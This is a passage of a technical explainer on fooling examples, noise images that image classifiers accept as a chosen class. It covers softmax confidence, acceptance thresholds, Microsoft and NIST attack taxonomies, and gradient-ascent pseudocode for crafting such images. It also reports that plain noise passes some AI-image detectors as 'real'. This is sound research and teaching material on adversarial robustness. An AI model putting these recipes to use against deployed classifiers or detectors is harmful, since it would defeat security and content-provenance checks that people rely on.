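# Noise that a classifier accepts as a chosen class: how targeted fooling examples are made, tested and defended against

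## What it means for a classifier to accept noise

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Developers train it on many labelled pictures, and a good one then labels most new pictures of the same kind correctly. A person looking at television static can say that it shows nothing on the list, but an ordinary classifier has no output for that answer, so it spreads its probability over the labels it has.

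In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced pictures that looked like static or abstract patterns but that a well-known classifier assigned to everyday categories with more than 99% confidence. Such a picture is a fooling example, an input that people cannot recognise as any class but that a classifier assigns to one with high confidence. An attacker usually picks a target class in advance and looks for noise that the classifier will assign to it.

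### From pixels to probabilities

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, 3,072 in all. The classifier is a function that turns this list into one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. With n classes and logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class k is

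pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) lists three properties of this function: every output is positive, the outputs sum to one, and a larger logit gives a higher probability. For noise, the sum is what matters. Take a classifier with only three classes, cat, dog and truck, and some invented logits:

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) |
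|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | 7, 4, 3 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 |
| First noise image | −2, −5, −6 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 |
| Second noise image | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The first noise image has a low score for every class, but its probabilities equal those of the photograph. Dividing by the sum removes any amount the logits share and leaves only the gaps between them. This is one reason some detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the largest logit instead of the largest probability, a score that *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) defines alongside the softmax. The second noise image shows that the softmax does not have to give noise a high probability for any class. It can split the probability evenly, which is the output that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*,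 would prefer for an input that belongs to no class. Ordinary training does not encourage this output, since every training picture comes with a class.

A classifier's confidence in a class is the probability it reports for that class. Confidence compares the classes with one another but does not measure how familiar the input is. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem for a model whose scores reflect how well each class explains the input. When an input is far from the training data, all the scores are small, but a standard softmax can still put nearly all the probability on one class, whereas people would divide it evenly among the classes.

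Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all logits by one constant so that the reported probabilities match the observed rate of correct answers on ordinary data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike anything in the training data, may still receive high softmax confidence after this adjustment.

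### Datasets and models

Most experiments on noise use three public datasets and a few model families. The sizes of the first two datasets come from *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026).

- MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck.
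- ImageNet, in its 2012 competition version, has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, one image is 150,528 numbers.
- AlexNet is an early convolutional network, one that slides small learned filters across the image. The copy that Nguyen and colleagues used gave the wrong top label for 42.6% of ImageNet test photographs.
- ResNet-50 is a later convolutional network with 50 layers and shortcut connections that carry signals past some of them.
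- A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and relates every patch to every other, with no sliding filters.
- CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which its developers trained to give matching pictures and captions similar outputs.

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. The user writes descriptions such as "a photo of a cat", and the system picks the one whose text output lies closest in direction to the image output, measured by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a vague but fitting description, and that white noise scores only slightly lower, about 0.25, against the same descriptions. They then computed images that looked like noise but scored at least 0.6, twice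 the level of a typical photograph, against descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". A string of meaningless letters worked equally well as the description. The image half of CLIP was a vision transformer, so the problem is not limited to convolutional networks.

### The acceptance threshold

A system that acts on a classifier's output often treats an input as genuine if its score reaches a set value and rejects it otherwise. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives this rule for a general score. When the score is the classifier's confidence, the set value is the acceptance threshold. A classifier accepts noise when its confidence for some class reaches this threshold even though the input belongs to no class.

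Researchers disagree on how high a probability the classifier must assign for noise to count as accepted. Goodfellow and colleagues counted any probability above 0.5 on noise as an error. Schott and colleagues required 0.9, while Salvatore and colleagues required 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. A success rate measured at one threshold is a poor guide to the rate at another.

The threshold should also be compared with the network's confidence on real pictures. Nguyen and colleagues ran their ImageNet network on all 50,000 validation photographs and found a median confidence of 60.3%. The median was 86.7% for photographs the network labelled correctly and 33.7% for the rest, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject more than half of the real photographs that this network gets right. On CIFAR-10, the same threshold is much less strict for a standard network, whose confidence is often 95% or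 higher. It is strict for networks trained to resist small changes. Salvatore and colleagues put the confidence of these networks at 60% to 70% on images they classify correctly, so a noise image that reaches 0.9 scores higher than a typical real one.

### The input gradient and kinds of access

Developers train a neural network by using backpropagation to compute how its error changes with each of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and then changing the weights slightly to reduce the error. Backpropagation works just as well for computing how fast a chosen output changes as each pixel value rises, with the weights held fixed. These rates, one per pixel value, make up the input gradient.

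For the logarithm of the target class's probability, pₜ, the softmax formula gives

∇ ln pₜ = ∇zₜ − (p₁∇z₁ + p₂∇z₂ + … + pₙ∇zₙ)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. A small step in this direction raises the target's logit relative to the average of all the logits, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose that brightening one pixel changes the logits for cat, dog and truck at rates of 2, −1 and −1, and that the three probabilities are equal. With cat as the target, the entry for that pixel is 2 − (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 2. The entry is positive, so the pixel should become brighter. The same calculation runs for every pixel at once.

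Computing this gradient directly requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's weights. Many attackers have only query access, or black-box access, which lets them submit inputs and read outputs. How much they can do depends on what the outputs contain. In their tests, Schott and colleagues distinguished score-based attacks, which estimate the gradient numerically from the model's reported scores, from decision-based attacks, which use no gradient information and need only the final label. They also ran transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the change on a substitute model and submits the resulting input to the real one.

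These differences matter because companies sell query access. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), guidance for security reviews at Microsoft, warns that many attacks begin with legitimate access to a programming interface. One of its review questions is whether the model returns raw confidence scores.

### Adversarial examples and fooling examples

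The better-known failure of classifiers starts from a real photograph. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a classifier give a photograph a different label by changing it too slightly for people to notice. They called the altered image an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the term for a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, such as a picture of a panda that the network no longer labels "panda".

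Szegedy and colleagues started with a photograph x and a target label, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier give x + r the target label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, and the average change was about 0.0065 on that scale. A search for a fooling example need not stay close to a photograph. It can return any image within the permitted pixel range, provided that the classifier's confidence in the target class exceeds the threshold and people recognise nothing in the image.

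A human observer can supply the correct label for an adversarial example, and the classifier's error is that it chooses a different one. For a fooling example, no label on the list is correct, so the error is the classifier's high confidence. Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, can't measure this error because there is no correct label to compare with the classifier's choice.

A person still has to check that the image doesn't look like the chosen class. Salvatore and colleagues ran the same search on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and nearly always got images that looked like noise, but for a few classes on the most resistant networks the search returned a recognisable horse, dog or deer. Those are not fooling examples, however high the classifier's confidence. Some of the images that Nguyen and colleagues produced are borderline, because they made sense to viewers who already knew the target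 class but would have meant nothing to anyone else.

A classifier that resists adversarial examples may still accept fooling examples, so a test with slightly altered images cannot replace a test with noise. Schott and colleagues tested an MNIST network that had gone through adversarial training, which means it was trained on images altered to cause errors. The network kept an accuracy of about 89% when an attacker could shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it still gave high confidence to unrecognisable images.

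### Why "random" misleads

An attacker computes fooling examples using knowledge of the model. They are often called random noise because they look random, but Marshall and colleagues more carefully describe "a white noise that is not random".

Salvatore and colleagues made a start image by drawing every pixel value at random, then followed the input gradient step by step until the confidence passed the threshold. (Other researchers start from a blank canvas, a photograph or the average of the dataset.) For standard networks, the finished image lay very close to its start image, on a scale where two unrelated noise images are about 512 apart in squared distance. So nearly everything a viewer sees in the finished image came from a random number generator, but the small correction that carries it over the threshold came from the gradient. The correction is also hard to see in simple statistics,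 because the power of the finished images from a standard network was essentially flat across spatial frequencies, from broad patches to fine grain, as it is for white noise.

Plain noise is drawn at random, without using the classifier, and it caused far fewer errors than computed noise when Szegedy and colleagues tested both on handwritten digits. The classifier still got 51% of the digits right under plain noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none right under computed noise with roughly one sixteenth of that spread. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, a recent paper, blurs this distinction by listing the addition of "carefully crafted random Gaussian noise" as a white-box attack, although anyone can draw such noise without having seen the model.

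Plain noise can fool a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of it to a digit classifier, which gave some digit a probability above 0.5 in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases. None of these errors was an 8, so an attacker who wanted an 8 from that classifier would have had to compute the noise. "Accepting noise" can therefore mean either that plain noise passes as some class or that computed noise passes as the class the attacker chose, and a test report should state which was measured.

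### Names for the phenomenon

Nguyen and colleagues introduced the name "fooling images", and "fooling examples" for inputs of any kind. Goodfellow and colleagues, who also published in December 2014, preferred "rubbish class examples" and treated the idea as an older one that Nguyen's team had made popular again. They defined a rubbish class example as any degenerate input that a person would place in none of the training categories, and the failure as a false positive on such an input. A rubbish class example therefore may or may not fool a classifier, whereas a fooling image has by definition already fooled one. Later authors tend to ignore the difference; for example, *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) uses the two names interchangeably.

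Schott and colleagues added the term "distal adversarials" for images that do not resemble the training set and typically look like noise but still get high confidence. "Distal" means far away, in contrast to minimal adversarial examples, which lie very close to a real picture. Security documents may use none of these terms. Marshall and colleagues call the noise case "targeted misclassification", a phrase that other authors also apply to altered photographs.

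## Why aiming at one class needs a chosen perturbation

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) lists four kinds of failure that an attacker may want to cause in a classifier, and Microsoft's threat-modelling guidance of November 2019 uses nearly the same four.

- Confidence reduction: the attacker lowers the classifier's confidence in its answer, so that the class becomes ambiguous.
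- Misclassification: the attacker changes the label to any class other than the original one.
- Targeted misclassification: the attacker produces an input that the classifier assigns to one specific class. The example in the paper is a set of speckles that a digit classifier reads as a digit.
- Source/target misclassification: the attacker takes a specific input, such as an image of a 0, and alters it until the classifier assigns it to a specific other class, such as 7.

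Papernot and colleagues place fooling images under targeted misclassification, because these images have no source class and the attacker makes them only to reach the target class. Misclassification and source/target misclassification both require an input that already belongs to a class. Confidence reduction makes little sense for noise, since a defender would want the classifier to have low confidence in every class.

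### How Microsoft and NIST treat the goals

Marshall and colleagues, who wrote the Microsoft guidance, give each goal a severity and a parallel from traditional computer security.

| Variant | What happens | Severity | Traditional parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, targeted misclassification | An input that is not a legitimate member of a class gets that class's label; it may look like noise | Critical | Remote elevation of privilege |
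| 1b, source/target misclassification | A given input gets the label the attacker wants | Critical | Remote elevation of privilege |
| 1c, random misclassification | An input gets any label except its legitimate one | Important | Non-persistent denial of service |
| 1d, confidence reduction | The correct label gets less confidence, or false alarms swamp the people who monitor the system | Important | Non-persistent denial of service |

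Elevation of privilege means an attacker gains rights the system never granted, and a remote attacker does this over a network. In a denial of service, the attacker stops a system from serving its users, and the non-persistent kind ends when the attack ends. "Important" is one step below "Critical" on Microsoft's scale.

Marshall and colleagues justify the parallel for variant 1a by saying that the attacker is now in control of the model. That is too strong for a single wrong label, which gives the attacker control of only one output. This matters a great deal if a door lock acts on that output, but very little if a photo album does. Marshall and colleagues also say, when introducing perturbation attacks as a group, that the result is not necessarily an elevation of privilege. The ranking of the goals is still reasonable, because an attacker who cannot choose the wrong label can disrupt a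 system but cannot make it take a particular action.

In variant 1c, "random" describes both the outcome, which can be any wrong label, and the usual method, which is to add random noise to the input. In variant 1a, the attacker computes the noise from knowledge of the model. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can also compute the perturbation (the change to the start image), and will usually need a much smaller one than with random noise.

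Microsoft no longer rates reports by this split. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) has a single entry, input perturbation, for attacks that make a model produce incorrect outputs. For a report to qualify, the researcher must start from valid inputs and show that altering them reliably makes the model answer wrongly and that this harms security. If only the attacker sees the manipulated response, the case is out of scope. In its later severity table, Microsoft reserves Critical for attacks that expose another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without any action by the user. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to Important. A companion triage guide by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) now lists the threats without severities and refers readers to the newer classification.

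Read strictly, the newer definition excludes most fooling examples, because an image that began as plain noise was never a valid input. Someone reporting such an image would first have to argue that the entry applies, then show what the system does with the false label.

The definitions in the US standards agency's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (NIST, 2025) also do not fully cover fooling examples. NIST calls an attack targeted if the attacker chooses the class and untargeted if the input ends up in any other incorrect class. Both are forms of evasion, which NIST defines as modifying an existing test sample into a similar one that gets a different prediction. In its image example, people still recognise the altered picture as its original class. A fooling example also has a class chosen by the attacker, but it has no original class and need not resemble any existing sample.

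The two organisations also disagree about what an untargeted attack damages. NIST counts all evasion as a violation of integrity, meaning that the system's predictions serve the attacker's aims, and reserves the category of availability for attacks that prevent other users from getting timely service. Microsoft compares random misclassification to denial of service, which is a standard example of an attack on availability. A reviewer who uses both documents may therefore have to classify the same result as two different kinds of harm.

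### The two goals as formulas

For a labelled picture, the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) writes the goals as two optimisation problems. Let x be the picture, y its correct label, t the target class, η the perturbation and ‖η‖ its size. The untargeted attacker solves

maximise L(f(x + η), y) subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε

where f gives the classifier's scores, L is the loss, which grows as the scores move away from the correct label, and ε is the largest change allowed. The targeted attacker solves

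minimise ‖η‖ subject to f(x + η)ₜ ≥ f(x + η)ⱼ + κ for every class j other than t

so the target must beat each other class by a margin of at least κ.

*Wild Patterns* (2017), another survey, calls the same goals error-generic and error-specific, and points out how little separates them mathematically. Define the margin of class k as its logit minus the largest of the other logits:

mₖ(x) = zₖ(x) − max zⱼ(x), with j ≠ k

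An untargeted attacker tries to push the margin of the correct class, m_y, below zero, while a targeted attacker tries to raise the margin of the target class, mₜ, above zero.

When the scores are logits, κ also fixes a minimum confidence. If the target's logit is at least κ above every other logit, each of the other n − 1 terms in the softmax sum is at most exp(−κ) times the target's term, so

pₜ ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−κ))

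Setting the right-hand side to 0.9 gives κ = ln(9(n − 1)), which is 2.20 for two classes, 4.39 for ten and 9.10 for a thousand. These values guarantee 90%, but a smaller margin may be enough when most of the other logits are far below the runner-up.

A fooling example needs neither x nor η as separate quantities. The attacker looks for any image x, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, such that

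pₜ(x) ≥ τ

where τ is the acceptance threshold, and people recognise nothing in x. Nobody has a formula for the condition about people.

### Why "any wrong label" means nothing for noise

The untargeted formula contains y, the correct label, but noise has no correct label. Using the classifier's own label for the start image as y would count a change from "frog" to "truck" on an image of static as a success, even though both labels are wrong and the change makes the classifier no worse.

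Dropping y altogether is no better. A classifier with a fixed list of classes gives every input a label, so any noise image succeeds if the attacker will accept any label. Requiring a particular class, but no minimum confidence, is only slightly harder. If a ten-class network labelled plain noise images evenly across its classes, about one in ten would get the wanted label, and the attacker could keep drawing new images until one did.

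A test that requires a minimum confidence but names no class can also be too easy to pass. The digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues accepted nearly all plain noise as some digit, which is a serious fault but not evidence that anyone can make it output a chosen digit. Getting it to accept noise as an 8 with high confidence would have been evidence, because plain noise never produced that result.

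A targeted attempt on noise is an achievement only if the attacker fixes the class and the confidence in advance, and plain noise doesn't already reach that confidence for that class. An attacker who picks a class at random will rarely choose the one the classifier most often assigns to noise when there are a thousand classes, but can easily do so when there are two.

### When plain noise gets the wanted label for nothing

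Many security classifiers have only two labels, such as "malicious" and "benign". For an input that has a correct label, targeted and untargeted attacks then have the same goal, because the only wrong label is the target. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that only one direction of error may matter. A maker of malware detectors may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

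A classifier with only two labels must give noise one of them, and it may be the one the attacker wants. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Fragile Reconstruction* on detectors that label an image "real" or "fake", where "fake" means made by a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. The detectors rebuild the image with parts of such a generator and compare the copy with the original. Copies of generated images tend to have less error than copies of photographs.

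Jiang and colleagues tested three methods for detecting AI-generated images, each set up for four image generators, and fed random noise to all twelve combinations. AEROBLADE labelled the noise "real" 100% of the time, whichever generator it was set up for. DIRE labelled it "real" 0% of the time when trained on images from the generator ADM. An attacker could therefore get AEROBLADE to accept noise as a real photograph without computing a perturbation, but drawing more noise would not have helped against that version of DIRE.

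The detectors' designs probably explain some of this. AEROBLADE, which needs no training of its own, compresses and decompresses an image, then compares the difference between the copy and the original with a threshold. Random noise compresses badly, so the difference is large, which counts as a sign of a real photograph. DIRE passes the pixel-by-pixel error to a trained classifier, so its output for noise depends on what that classifier learned. Jiang and colleagues conclude that architecture and training data together determine a default label for unfamiliar inputs.

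They use this default to explain another result. When they computed perturbations on one detector and applied them to pictures shown to a different one, accuracy usually fell to about 50% on test sets that were half real and half fake. The attack was meant to flip labels in both directions, but the second detector gave nearly every image the same label, which is right for half of such a set. With AEROBLADE as the second detector, average accuracy was 50.00%, with no variation across the combinations of generators. The test with pure noise makes it plausible that the attacked pictures received the default label, though it doesn't prove that their reconstruction errors resemble those of noise. If the attacker wants the default label, a figure like this overstates the attacker's skill.

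Developers can try to choose which class a model gives plain noise by default. *FIND* (2026) trained a detector of generated images with several kinds of added noise, including pure noise images labelled synthetic. A detector trained this way will probably call plain noise fake, but the pure noise images did not make it better at detecting generated images. Average accuracy was highest, at 88.35%, when *FIND* only added noise to real photographs and labelled the results synthetic, and was 85.72% when it included pure noise images as well.

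Real attackers also seem to use simple methods when the label they want is easy to get. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. These examples were altered web pages, not noise, but they show that an attacker can get the wanted label from a two-class system without computing a perturbation.

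### A linear example

A simplified classifier shows why plain noise fails when the start image does not already favour the target. The start image is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, giving 3,072 values, each between 0.2 and 0.8. Each value can move by up to 0.2 in either direction without leaving the permitted range. The classifier has ten classes with equal logits at the start, so each class has a confidence of 10%. The target's logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01 in no visible pattern. The other nine logits never change.

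If the target's logit rises by g, its confidence becomes

pₜ = exp(g) / (exp(g) + 9)

For 90% confidence, exp(g) must be 81, so g must be ln 81, or 4.39. This is the margin found above for ten classes.

An attacker who knows the weights raises every pixel value whose weight is positive and lowers every one whose weight is negative. Moving each value by s adds 0.01s to the logit, so all the values together add 3,072 × 0.01 × s = 30.72s. To gain 4.39, the attacker needs s = 0.143, which is within the available 0.2.

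Now suppose that someone without the weights moves every value by the same 0.143 but tosses a coin for each direction. Each value then adds either +0.00143 or −0.00143 to the logit. The average total is zero, because the positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. The contributions are independent, so their variances add up, and the standard deviation of the total is

√3,072 × 0.00143 = 55.4 × 0.00143 = 0.079

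The required gain of 4.39 is about 55 standard deviations from the average. A step of 0.143 is only just large enough when every direction is correct, so all 3,072 coin flips would have to come out right. The chance of that is about 1 in 10⁹²⁵.

The random pattern raises the target's logit about half the time. The other logits stay equal in this example, so any rise makes the target the top label, and counting labels alone would give a success rate of about 50%. But a rise of one standard deviation brings the target's confidence to only 10.7%.

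The same calculation works for any number of pixel values n, weight size w and step size s. Steps that follow the signs of the weights gain nws. Random steps have a standard deviation of √n × ws. The ratio is

nws / (√n × ws) = √n

The weight and step sizes cancel, so the ratio depends only on the number of inputs. It is 28 for an MNIST image, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for an ImageNet image of the usual size. The sum of aligned contributions grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the sum of random ones grows only with its square root, so knowing the weights helps more on larger images.

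Even the strongest random noise typically falls far short of the required gain. Suppose that the classifier's logits are equal for a grey image with every value at 0.5, and that a coin toss then sets each value to 0 or 1. These are the largest possible steps from grey, but the standard deviation of the target's logit is only 0.28, so the required gain is still about 16 standard deviations.

The attacker can get some directions wrong, however. With steps of 0.2, getting 86% of them right is enough, while a random pattern typically gets between 49% and 51% right. An attacker who can only estimate the directions, for instance by sending queries to the model, may therefore still succeed.

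Jiang and colleagues measured a similar contrast on real detectors, starting from pictures instead of noise. They limited each perturbation to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. With random noise of this size, DIRE was still about 85% accurate and LaRE², the third detection method in their study, about 75% accurate on images that involved the generator FLUX. Perturbations computed with full access to the detectors reduced the accuracy of all twelve combinations to nearly zero. In most combinations, they also changed the features the detectors use more than random noise did.

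### What the linear example leaves out

Real networks rarely have weights of equal size. When the weights differ, the ratio is the sum of their absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is never more than √n. If only 100 of the 3,072 values had any effect, all equally large, the ratio would be 10. Random steps would still be very unlikely to match chosen ones, but the advantage of choosing would be much smaller than the size of the image suggests.

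Keeping the other nine logits fixed is a milder simplification. If their weights were also ±0.01 but unrelated to the target's, the attacker's steps would change each of those logits by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.079, which is small next to 4.39. In a real network, related classes often share features, so a change that raises the "truck" logit may also raise the "automobile" logit. The attacker then has to increase the difference between the two logits.

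The assumption of equal starting logits matters most. A classifier may favour some classes on unperturbed noise, as the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues did. If the target starts with a lead of b over nine equal competitors, the attacker needs a gain of only 4.39 − b, and if the lead is large enough, plain noise passes the threshold. A starting lead also explains the two-class exception. With two classes, the required gain falls to 2.20, but the ratio between chosen and random steps remains √n. Plain noise gets the wanted label from AEROBLADE because the detector already gives that label by default.

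A real network also responds nonlinearly to its input. Papernot and colleagues trained a tiny network with two inputs to compute the logical AND, which should be 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 moved the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When either input was near 0, changes had little effect. No fixed weight describes both regions, so someone attacking a real network usually recomputes the gradient as the image changes. Papernot and colleagues still attribute the vulnerability partly to most components of these networks being close to linear.

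Finally, the example assumes that the weights have no visible pattern, so that the finished image looks like noise. Papernot and colleagues ran their algorithm on a digit classifier, starting from an empty image, and obtained one image for each of the ten digits. The classifier gave all ten images the chosen label, but the researchers could clearly recognise the target digit in the images for 0, 2, 3 and 5, so at most six were fooling images.

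## Making the example with access to gradients

In the linear example, the attacker could compute the whole perturbation at once. Against a real network, an attacker with white-box access usually takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. The attacker has to choose a starting image, an objective to increase, a rule for turning the gradient into a step, a way to keep pixel values valid and a stopping rule.

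### The basic procedure

Salvatore and colleagues used projected gradient ascent. In the version below, f(x) stands for the logits, t for the target class, α for the step size, τ for the acceptance threshold and T for the maximum number of steps.

```
x ← random image, each value uniform between 0 and 1
p ← softmax(f(x))
n ← 0
while p[t] < τ and n < T:
    g ← gradient of ln p[t] with respect to x
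    x ← x + α · g
    x ← clip(x, 0, 1)
    p ← softmax(f(x))
    n ← n + 1
return x
```

The clip function replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. This gives the valid image closest to the one the step produced, which is why the method is called "projected". The usual attack on a photograph also pulls the image back to within a small distance of that photograph after every step, but this search has no such limit.

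The loop ends when the confidence reaches τ (0.9 on CIFAR-10) or the steps run out. It returns an image either way, so a tester has to check the final confidence before counting a success. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues used the same loop to increase cosine similarity instead of confidence.

Starting from noise does not make the search unusually easy. When Salvatore and colleagues searched for "truck" images starting from photographs of other classes, the finished images were slightly closer to their starting points than those made from noise. Networks with a larger distance for noise also tended to have a larger distance for photographs.

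### The choice of objective

To make the example, one can increase the target's probability pₜ, the logarithm of that probability, or the margin, meaning the target's logit minus the largest other logit. These quantities have different slopes with respect to the target's logit. The probability's slope is pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is tiny when the classifier has many classes. With 1,000 equally likely classes, it is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. The logarithm's slope is 1 − pₜ, or 0.999 at the same point. The margin's slope is always 1.

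| Target's probability | Slope of the probability | Slope of the log-probability | Slope of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The linear classifier from the previous section shows how much the choice of objective can matter. Suppose it has 1,000 classes with equal starting logits, the target class keeps its 3,072 weights of ±0.01, and the other logits stay fixed. The pixel values start far enough from 0 and 1 that none are clipped. With a step size of 1, reaching 90% confidence takes 30 steps when maximizing the margin, about 58 with the log-probability and about 3,340 with the probability. Nearly all of those 3,340 steps are taken while the probability is still very low.

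However, the probability and its logarithm have gradients that point in the same direction, because

∇pₜ = pₜ ∇ln pₜ

The gradients of the target class's probability and of its logarithm point in the same direction and differ only in length. An attacker who uses only the sign of each entry, or rescales the gradient to a fixed length, therefore takes the same steps with either one. A larger step size can also compensate for a shorter gradient. Nguyen and colleagues followed the gradient of the probability on ImageNet and still reached 99.99% confidence.

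The gradient of the margin can point in a different direction from the gradient of the log-probability. As the formula for the input gradient showed, a log-probability step raises the target's logit against a weighted average in which more probable rivals count for more. The gradient of the margin is ∇zₜ − ∇zⱼ, where j is the strongest rival alone. If one rival holds nearly all the remaining probability, the two directions are almost the same. If 999 rivals are tied, a margin step accounts for only one of them, and another may become the strongest at the next step. The log-probability is the safer choice at the start of a search among many classes. The margin is more useful near the end, when an attacker wants very high confidence and the gradient of the log-probability is close to zero. Salvatore and colleagues list both the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln pₜ for a single target, and a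 loss on logit differences as typical choices for gradient attacks.

### Other starts and step rules

Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the search to one step. They drew a sample of Gaussian noise, in which each value comes from a bell curve, and moved it once in the direction that increased the target's probability. Their text describes adding a multiple of the gradient, while the caption to their example images describes a step that uses only its sign. They counted an attempt as a success if the classifier gave the target a probability of at least 0.5. Otherwise, they drew new noise and tried again.

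On CIFAR-10, attempts succeeded 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks but 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class. At that rate, an attacker needs about four attempts on average to produce an example classified as an airplane, and has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

For comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a convolutional network 1,000 samples of plain noise, and it assigned 93.4% of them to some class with a probability above 0.5. Frogs made up 49.7% of these errors, so about 46% of the samples passed as frogs without a gradient step, while none passed as trucks. The perfect score for trucks is therefore much better evidence that the gradient step works than the perfect score for frogs.

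Goodfellow and colleagues expected the method to do worse with more classes, because a step towards one class is then more likely to raise another by accident. Their formula doesn't clip pixel values, and values drawn from a bell curve have no limits, so some can fall outside the range an image file can store. A tester who needs an image file should add clipping and measure the success rate again.

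Papernot and colleagues, whose digit images appeared in the previous section, started from an empty image and changed only the pixels that did most to raise the target's score while lowering the combined score of the other classes. Their method changes a few pixels a lot, whereas the basic procedure usually changes nearly all of them a little.

Minimum-change methods also try to stay close to the start image. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, describe how attacks of this kind, including a well-known one by Carlini and Wagner, replace a strict distance limit with a penalty. For a chosen target, the attacker can minimise

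λ‖x − x₀‖ − ln pₜ(x)

where x₀ is the start image and λ sets the price of moving away from it. Such a search can also start from a solid black or white image. From black it can only brighten pixels, and from white it can only darken them, so the finished image shows roughly how few marks the classifier needs before it accepts a blank canvas as the target.

Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of all the ImageNet training pictures. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255, about one brightness level, to break the symmetry, then ran the gradient search until the classifier's confidence in the target reached 99.99%. Different draws of the noise led to different final images for the same class. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the average picture from the results before printing them, so the published images show what the search added, not the exact images the classifier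 received.

Their stopping rule was much stricter than 90%. If all the other logits are equal, it raises the required margin from 9.1 to 16.1.

### Starting from a photograph and keeping its label

An attacker can also start with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and destroy the picture while preserving the label. Borji (2022), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, described this as a targeted attack in which the target is the true class. For a photograph x with correct label y, the new image x′ must satisfy

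D(x, x′) > ε and label(x′) = y

where D is a measure of distance. Both conditions are the reverse of those for an ordinary adversarial example. The minimum distance stands in for the requirement that people no longer recognise the picture, though no distance can guarantee that.

In the 2022 experiments, each step moved every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that lowered the loss for the correct label. With a step of 0.9 on MNIST, the image became almost completely unrecognisable, and the classifier kept the correct label for about 75% of images after one step and more than 99% after five. The update formula clips the image to within ε of the original. This sets a maximum distance but does not enforce the minimum, so the method relies on large steps to make the image unrecognisable. The CIFAR-10 network in the same study was weak, with a test accuracy of about 61%.

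Nie and colleagues wrote the task as a constrained problem:

minimise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ δ

where J is the classification loss and δ the minimum distance. Their basic method takes N steps of size δ/N along the sign of the gradient. This may leave the image closer than δ, because a pixel can move up in one step and down in the next. Nie and colleagues accept this if δ is large enough for the picture to change substantially, and suggest continuing until the image reaches the distance if the limit must hold strictly.

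They compared signed steps with steps along the full gradient, rescaled to a fixed length. They also tried both with momentum, which adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to the current one:

g ← μg + ∇J/‖∇J‖₁

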